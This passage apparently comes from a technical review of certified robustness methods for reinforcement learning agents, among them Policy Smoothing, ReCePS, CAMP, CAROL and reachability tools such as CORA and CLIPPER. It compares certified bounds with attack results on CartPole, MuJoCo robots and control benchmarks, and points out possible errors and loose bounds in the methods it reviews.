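One possible explanation is that the baseline was too low. Mu and colleagues think Policy Smoothing loses information by dividing the return into thresholds. It does so only if the thresholds are too far apart. With thresholds every 50 points on CartPole, an agent that always scores 190 would get credit for only 150. *CAMP in the Odyssey* avoids this loss by placing a threshold at every sampled return.

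Another possible explanation is that the ReCePS bound was too high. The ReCePS optimisation, like Policy Smoothing's, needs the lowest return that the game allows. Mu and colleagues describe an algorithm that solves the problem for sampled returns. If the program also takes the lowest return from the sample, it would certify 200 points for the perfect CartPole agent at every budget, which no valid certificate could do.

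This second explanation would fit the results. The error would grow with the budget and shrink as σ rises, because noisier agents produce more low returns, which moves the lowest sampled return towards the true minimum. Mu and colleagues suggest instead that more noise makes the returns vary more, so their estimates become less accurate. The cause may also be more ordinary, since doubling σ at a fixed budget halves B/σ, and the choice of sampling correction then matters less. In the table above, the two columns differ by 62 points at 2σ and by 22 points at σ. It should be possible to test these explanations with the published code.

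The budgets on Freeway are also very large compared with the noise. A budget of 0.4 is 13σ at σ = 0.03 and 8σ at σ = 0.05. With 10,000 returns, no valid certificate of this kind can guarantee more than about 5% of the maximum score at 5σ, even for an agent that never failed in the sample. Both curves should therefore be close to 0 beyond 5σ, which is a budget of 0.15 at σ = 0.03 and 0.25 at σ = 0.05.

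The attack experiments can't answer the question either. Mu and colleagues used the attack procedure of Kumar and colleagues, which has an early stopping rule that can leave the observed returns far above even an exact bound. The attacks could therefore easily fail to reveal that a bound is somewhat too high.

For the ℓ1 certificate, they tested noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2 on CartPole, with budgets up to 0.5, and used the same settings as before on Freeway. They again followed Kumar and colleagues' procedure, whose budget is in ℓ2. If they kept the ℓ2 budget, the attacks could exceed the ℓ1 budget that the certificate covers, and the attacked return would no longer be an upper bound on the worst case for that budget.

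### When the attacker changes actions

ReCePS can also certify an agent against an attacker who changes a limited number of its actions, provided the agent already acts partly at random. If the agent has two actions and takes the one it doesn't prefer with probability e, an attacker who reverses the preference at one step makes the originally preferred action (1 − e)/e times less likely. With k reversals, the probability of a whole episode can change by a factor of up to [(1 − e)/e]ᵏ.

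Mu and colleagues limit these ratios with the Rényi divergence, which is based on the average of zᵝ. A larger β gives more weight to episodes that the attack makes much more likely. As with λ, they tune β to get the highest bound.

They tested this certificate on CartPole with up to 10 changed actions. By design, the agent took the worse action with probability 0.16 or 0.3 in both training and testing. They adapted an attack by Lin and colleagues that changes an action only when the Q-values of the best and worst actions differ by more than a threshold. More randomness made the agent more robust, but the results are again reported as curves.

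We can calculate the best bound that any certificate based on returns could give in this setting. Suppose the agent reaches some target score in 99% of episodes without an attack, in spite of its random moves. Leaving out sampling error, the certified probability of reaching the target is:

| Actions changed | Departs with probability 0.16 | Departs with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
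| 3 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 |

The Rényi divergence gives lower certified values in some cases. For example, with 10 changes and a departure probability of 0.3, the best β certifies only about 0.17 instead of 0.37. Calculating the bound directly with the Neyman–Pearson lemma would avoid this loss.

A low bound may still be accurate here. With 10 changes, an attacker can force enough pushes in one direction to topple the pole at the start of the episode, unless the agent's random moves prevent this. The attack by Lin and colleagues handles each step separately, so it doesn't search for such a run of pushes. The return under this attack may therefore be far above the true worst case.

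### Certifying a cautious objective

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends ReCePS to agents that care about bad outcomes more than the mean does. It bounds the exponential utility of the return R:

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)]

Here β measures the attitude to risk and is unrelated to the β in the Rényi divergence. A negative β means caution. For β near 0, U is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so variability in the return lowers U when β is negative. For example, a policy that always earns 2 points and one that earns 0 or 4 with equal probability both have a mean of 2, but at β = −1 their utilities are 2 and 0.68.

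The certificate works like ReCePS but uses the negative of exp(βR) in place of the return. For a cautious agent, U is never higher than the mean return, so a lower bound on U is also a lower bound on the mean. This bound is usually loose because it includes the penalty for risk.

Policy Smoothing could certify this utility without a new theorem, because U rises whenever the probabilities of reaching each score rise. In the invented game at β = −1, the utility is 2.28 without an attack. Shifting every probability by B = σ lowers it to 1.45, while the certified mean is 1.88. For the same reason as before, 1.45 is the best possible value for a certificate based on returns.

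The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. This is safe for ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets because Kumar and colleagues proved that spreading the budget over many steps can't do more damage in the worst case. The assumption matters for p above 2. Spreading an ℓ4 budget evenly over 200 steps can produce an ℓ2 size about 3.8 times as large as using it all on a single number in the first observation. The claim to cover every finite p therefore needs another argument. The experiments use only ℓ1 and ℓ2.

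The paper states and proves the correct total variation limit for Gaussian noise, but its hockey-stick limit seems to contain a mistake. In the notation used here, the printed formula has log(λ)/(2B) where the standard result has σ log(λ)/B. The two agree only when σ is 0.5. At other noise levels, the printed formula understates how far an attack can move the distribution, which would make the bound too high. The experiments use σ = 0.5 for a machine-maintenance problem, but 0.2 for CartPole and 0.05 for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. If the program used the printed formula, the ℓ2 bounds for CartPole and Lunar Lander are unreliable.

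The budgets for Lunar Lander run up to 1, or 20σ. Certifying even the median at 20σ would require showing that failures occur in fewer than one in 10⁸⁸ episodes. Valid bounds should therefore be close to the lowest possible value over most of this range.

The experiments compare certified bounds with each other and include no attacks, so they don't measure the gap between certified bounds and observed worst-case returns. The main finding is that cautious training usually raises the bound, even a bound on the ordinary mean return. On Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

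The maintenance problem suggests why. A repair costs 2 while the machine runs and 5 after it has worn out. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and a cautious agent sets this threshold lower. The paper argues that small errors in judging the wear change a cautious agent's decision less often. An extremely cautious agent repairs the machine so early that the extra cost outweighs this benefit.

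### Training an agent for a higher bound

*CAMP in the Odyssey* had already trained agents to obtain higher certificates in 2025. It keeps the Policy Smoothing bound and changes how the agent learns. For each noisy observation, training penalises a small difference between the Q-values of the best action and the runner-up. Applying this penalty directly makes the Q-values too high and the training unstable. CAMP therefore trains a second network in the ordinary way, and the main network learns to imitate the second network's choices while increasing the difference between Q-values.

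The comparison uses the same certificate and 10,000 episodes for each agent, so the results are evidence of a real improvement in the bound. The largest gain was on CartPole with five frames per observation. At σ = 0.4 and episode budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, CAMP's certified return was twice that of an agent trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. The bounds also rose clearly on Highway but only slightly on Atari games. CAMP took about twice as long to train in most environments, for example 28 GPU hours instead of 13 on one-round Pong.

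It is less clear why the method works. The paper presents the smallest difference between the two highest Q-values over 10,000 games as the most important sign of robustness. On CartPole, this difference was 0 for agents trained in other ways and at most about 0.0002 for CAMP. A difference that small gives an action almost no protection. A better test would measure how often the difference is small when a wrong action would reduce the agent's reward.

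The CAMP agents also did better under attack in most tests. The attacks were PGD and AutoPGD, a version that adjusts its step size automatically. Each result is an average over 1,000 episodes. On Highway, agents trained with ordinary noise lost much of their return at episode budgets of 0.4 or more, while the CAMP agents trained with noise lost none.

All the agents did better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. According to the paper, the attacks use their budget from the first step instead of saving it for the most damaging moments. They also have the same early stopping rule as the attack by Kumar and colleagues. CAMP raised both the certified returns and the returns under attack, so a higher bound in these experiments doesn't imply a smaller gap between the two.

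## Can a model of the environment give higher bounds?

CAMP changes how the agent learns, but its certificate still uses only the returns of noisy episodes. Another kind of certificate uses the rules for how the environment moves from one state to the next. A program starts with the set of states the agent could be in, works out every action an attacker could cause there, and finds every state that could follow. It repeats this at each step and adds up the lowest reward in each set to get a lower bound on the return. The agent needs no added noise, and the bound holds against adaptive attackers because the sets contain every state they could cause.

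Wu and colleagues' tree search also uses the rules of the game, but it plays out one trajectory at a time. A method that works with sets of states can also handle agents with continuous actions, because a set can contain infinitely many states.

### A cart that misjudges its position

Suppose a cart starts at position 1 and should move to position 0. At each step, the policy moves it by −0.5 times the observed position, which halves the distance if the observation is correct. The reward is 1 minus the cart's distance from 0 after the move, but never less than 0. An attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.1.

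The simplest program describes the possible positions by an interval. After one step, the cart is between 0.45 and 0.55. The next observation is therefore between 0.35 and 0.65, and the next move between −0.325 and −0.175. Adding the position and move intervals puts the cart between 0.125 and 0.375. But to reach 0.125, the cart would have to be at 0.45 and be observed at 0.65. That requires an observation error of 0.2, twice the permitted error. The interval calculation includes this impossible case because it treats the position and the move as unrelated.

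| Step | True range of positions | Range from intervals | True lowest reward | Lowest reward from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.175 to 0.325 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.038 to 0.213 | −0.113 to 0.363 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 4 | −0.031 to 0.156 | −0.344 to 0.469 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| **Total** | | | **2.76** | **2.24** |

The true worst case is 2.76, because the attacker can force the lowest reward at every step by always making the cart look 0.1 closer to its goal. In other games, there may be no single attack that does this, and adding up the lowest reward from each step then makes the bound even looser.

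The error also grows with the horizon. After t steps, the computed interval extends 0.1(1.5ᵗ − 1) on either side of the unattacked position, while the true range extends only 0.1(1 − 0.5ᵗ). After 10 steps, these distances are 5.7 and 0.1.

A better program tracks how the move depends on the position. If δ is the attacker's change, the new position is x − 0.5(x + δ) = 0.5x − 0.5δ, which gives the true range. A neural network rarely has such a simple formula, but linear functions can bound its output from above and below. If a program can show only that the policy's move is within 0.02 of −0.5 times the observation, the range never extends more than 0.14 on either side.

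| Steps | Return without an attack | True worst case | Bound from linear functions | Bound from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.06 | 2.76 | 2.63 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 8.10 | 7.74 | 2.55 |
| 20 | 19.00 | 17.10 | 16.34 | 2.55 |

The linear bound stays close to the true worst case only because the margin of 0.02 is constant. A real network is curved, so two lines usually fit it less closely over a wider range of inputs. A wider set of states then widens the margin, which widens the next set even more.

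In several dimensions, the shape of the sets causes a further error. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45° at each step. After the first step, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. If each later step turns the previous box and draws a new one around it, the box is 32 times as wide as the square after 10 steps, although the square has stayed the same size.

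A program can limit these errors by bounding several steps together, but this takes more computation. *Closed-loop* verification tools, which analyse a controller together with the system it controls, can analyse one step at a time or several at once. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the first approach "concrete" and the second "symbolic".

### CAROL and its learned model

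*CAROL* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2024) certifies reward bounds for simulated robots without using their equations of motion. It trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and computes the bounds in this learned model.

The certificate relies on abstract interpretation, which runs a calculation on a simple description of many values at once. CAROL describes them with a box, which gives a range for each number in the state. Each operation takes ranges as input and returns a range that contains every possible result.

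At each step, CAROL widens the box of true states by ε to cover every false observation, and passes the result through the policy to bound the action. It then passes the true states and the actions through the model, and widens the resulting box to allow for the model's errors. CAROL adds up the lowest reward from each box. Because the model's predictions are partly random, it repeats the calculation with different random draws and averages the totals.

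Training uses the same calculation. A penalty computed from the boxes steers the policy towards behaviour that CAROL can certify, and the program adjusts the penalty's weight during training. To save time, the training calculation uses plain intervals and covers only one step ahead, while the final certificates use linear bounds.

The guarantee depends on the allowance for the model's errors. Yang and colleagues would ideally use the largest error over all states and actions, but they cannot measure it, so they estimate the error from the trajectories of random policies and choose an allowance intended to cover it with 90% probability. Random policies may give a poor estimate, since a robot that moves at random soon falls over and rarely visits the states that a fast-running robot does.

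Their theorem subtracts a penalty for cases where the allowance is too small, and this penalty grows with the horizon. If the allowance held with 90% probability at each step, independently of the others, it would hold throughout 10 steps only 35% of the time and throughout 20 steps only 12% of the time.

### What CAROL certifies

Yang and colleagues tested four robots in the MuJoCo physics engine: Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant. Their certificates cover an ℓ∞ change of 1/255 to each observation. They plot the certified reward per step, averaged over 25 start states, for several horizons.

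CAROL's bounds were higher than those of the same learning algorithm without the robustness penalty, but they were good for only a small part of an episode, which can last 1,000 steps. CAROL could no longer give a good bound at 10 steps on Ant or at 20 steps on HalfCheetah.

Most of the difficulty probably comes from the growth of the boxes, not from the allowance for model errors. Setting the allowance to zero raised the bounds and gave reasonable results for Walker over longer horizons, but the general pattern hardly changed.

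The attack experiments used full episodes and much larger perturbations. The MAD attack, which changes the agent's action as much as possible, had a budget 13 to 19 times the certified one. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes, without and with the attack. MBPO is the learning algorithm CAROL builds on, and RADIAL-PPO is the counterpart of RADIAL-RL for robots.

| Robot and attack ε | CAROL | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
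|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,290 → 3,201 | 3,246 → 2,874 | 3,424 → 3,214 | 3,547 → 3,100 |
| Walker, 0.05 | 3,784 → 3,774 | 3,816 → 3,617 | 4,272 → 4,444 | 2,935 → 3,023 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.075 | 5,822 → 3,962 | 7,706 → 2,315 | 3,194 → 3,232 | 3,687 → 3,410 |
| Ant, 0.05 | 5,697 → 5,362 | 4,052 → 406 | 5,369 → 5,327 | 4,694 → 4,479 |

The attack sizes and horizons differ, so subtracting a certified reward from one of these returns would not give a meaningful gap. Yang and colleagues also ran MAD from the same start state as the certificate and plotted both rewards over a range of horizons. The gap was fairly small at short horizons and grew at longer ones. They suggest that the attack may be too weak or that the certificate's errors accumulate. Both explanations are plausible, since MAD does not plan ahead and stronger attacks have produced much lower returns for other robot policies.

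To compare training methods, the CAROL paper fits five new environment models to data from random policies and certifies every agent in them. CAROL's agents had consistently better certificates than those trained with SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO. On Ant, though, SA-PPO lost less than 1% of its return under the MAD attack. Its lower certificate may reflect a real weakness that MAD missed, or a network that is harder to bound. CAROL has an advantage in this test because it trains its policies to keep the boxes small.

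### Controllers with known equations

Engineers have studied the same problem under the name "reachability analysis", usually with exact equations for the system. They prove that a controller reaches a goal or avoids a danger from every state in a starting set. Such a proof also gives a bound on reward if the agent earns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early approaches that passed bounds on the controller to existing reachability tools often greatly overestimated the reachable set. Current tools overestimate it less. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between four tools on 12 benchmark systems. One of them, CORA, represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, curved shapes that can follow a rotation more closely than boxes can. *Closing the Loop*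 (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces another tool, CLIPPER, which uses boxes but can split them into smaller ones at any step.

The next table gives the computing times for a successful proof. CORA analysed motion in continuous time, while CLIPPER analysed a discrete-time version of each system. The times come from different experiments, so small differences mean little.

| System | Numbers in the state | Control steps | CORA | CLIPPER |
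|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle, a simple car | 4 | 50 | 8.0 s | 79 s |
| Attitude of a rotating body | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 865 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 106 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227 s | Not tested |

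The CartPole proof covers 10 seconds with a control decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 steps. This is far longer than the 10 steps in Wu and colleagues' tree search, but the task is different because the controller can choose any force within a range and nobody falsifies its observations. CORA also needed a smaller starting set, with each side reduced to 40% of its original length.

In most of these benchmarks, the starting state is uncertain but the controller observes it correctly. Covering false observations would mean widening the controller's input at every step, which would make the sets grow faster. An attack on the actions is easier to cover, because CLIPPER's equations already include a bounded disturbance at each step. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that are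 uncertain about the state.

Splitting takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. Halving a box along every dimension gives 16 pieces for a state with 4 variables and 4,096 for a state with 12. CLIPPER therefore chooses the splits that seem most likely to tighten the bound. In two tests with 96 pieces each, Akinwande and colleagues found that splitting at intermediate steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15% to 25% longer.

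Training also greatly affects how quickly a controller can be verified. In the navigation task, a robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA verified the robustly trained controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, which it could verify only by splitting the set repeatedly. The robust controller learned from whole sets of possible states instead of single states. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method of this kind, in which one part of the training objective rewards accurate value estimates and another rewards robustness.

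### Where proof and simulation meet

The clearest example of a small gap comes from VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. In the benchmark, the other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending. If the pilot always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer together, CORA proves that they stay far enough apart over 10 steps when the initial descent rate is 19.5 feet per second. At 22.5 feet per second, a simulated flight enters the danger zone.

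If a safe flight had a return of 1 and any other flight 0, the certified and observed worst-case returns would both be 1 at the lower speed and 0 at the higher speed. The proof and the simulation each took about a tenth of a second. The proof covers every starting altitude in the range, but only this one way of choosing the acceleration. A pilot who first moves away could receive different advice later, so the most dangerous choice at each step may not produce the most dangerous flight.

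In spacecraft docking, simulations looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". The equations of motion are linear and easy to handle. With the thrusters off, the range of possible positions would widen by only about 11 metres on each side in 40 seconds. Most of the excess growth therefore seems to come from the bounds on the neural network, and knowing the dynamics exactly doesn't remove it.

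### When the model changes the answer

A proof for one model of the environment may not hold for another. CORA proved that three controllers meet their goals in continuous time: two for TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight, and one for a single pendulum. Akinwande and colleagues tested the same benchmarks in discrete time and found simulated runs that missed the goals.

The discrete model of TORA uses forward Euler steps, which assume that the rate of change stays constant during each step. For a cart swinging freely on TORA's spring, a step of 0.5 seconds increases the size of the swing by 12%. Over the benchmark's 10 steps, the modeled swing would roughly triple, while the real swing would stay the same size. An exact proof about the discrete model could therefore be wrong about the physical cart.

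Smoothing does not need an accurate model of the environment if the noisy episodes take place where the agent will work. Its certificate then accounts for friction, delays and anything else a model might omit. If the episodes come from a simulator, the certificate also depends on the simulator's accuracy, but smoothing still does not need equations that a program can bound.

### The same systems under smoothing

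The cart example shows what knowing the dynamics adds. Suppose the cart's policy adds noise with σ = 0.1 to each observation. Over four steps, the attacker's episode budget is 0.2, or 2σ, and the percentile bound certifies a median return of about 2.75, ignoring sampling error. This is higher than the linear-function bound of 2.63 and almost equal to the true worst case.

The smoothing budget grows in proportion to √H as the horizon H gets longer, even though the effect of each mistake on the cart halves at every step. With 10,000 episodes, the percentile bound can cover at most 11 steps. Covering 200 steps would require a σ of 0.41, which is larger than most of the cart's distances from its goal. A program that is given the dynamics can account for the halving, so it can certify 200 steps without noise.

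CAROL has not shown this advantage on Hopper. Its certificate covers attacks that change each of the observation's 11 numbers by up to 1/255, an ℓ2 change of at most 0.013 per step. Sun, Gao and Weng's smoothed Hopper agents use σ = 0.2, and their 1,000 sampled episodes are enough to certify a median return over 1,000 steps for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.017 per step. If the two studies scaled observations in the same way, smoothing could cover CAROL's attack for a full episode, but it would guarantee only the median return of the noisy policy.

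Yang and colleagues describe the attacker in Policy Smoothing as weaker than theirs. It is weaker in that it cannot predict the agent's noise, but it can use its whole budget on one observation, which CAROL's attacker cannot do. The main difference is that smoothing requires a policy that still performs well with noise.

Smoothing has an even greater advantage when observations are large. It can certify an Atari agent that sees thousands of pixels because its formula does not depend on their number. A reachability tool would have to bound how the image changes as well as how the game does, including sudden events such as a ball bouncing off a paddle. The largest systems in the table above have only 12 state variables and smooth equations of motion. Even for one of these, the quadrotor, Akinwande and colleagues found that none of the four tools that could handle its controller completed the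 proof in discrete time.
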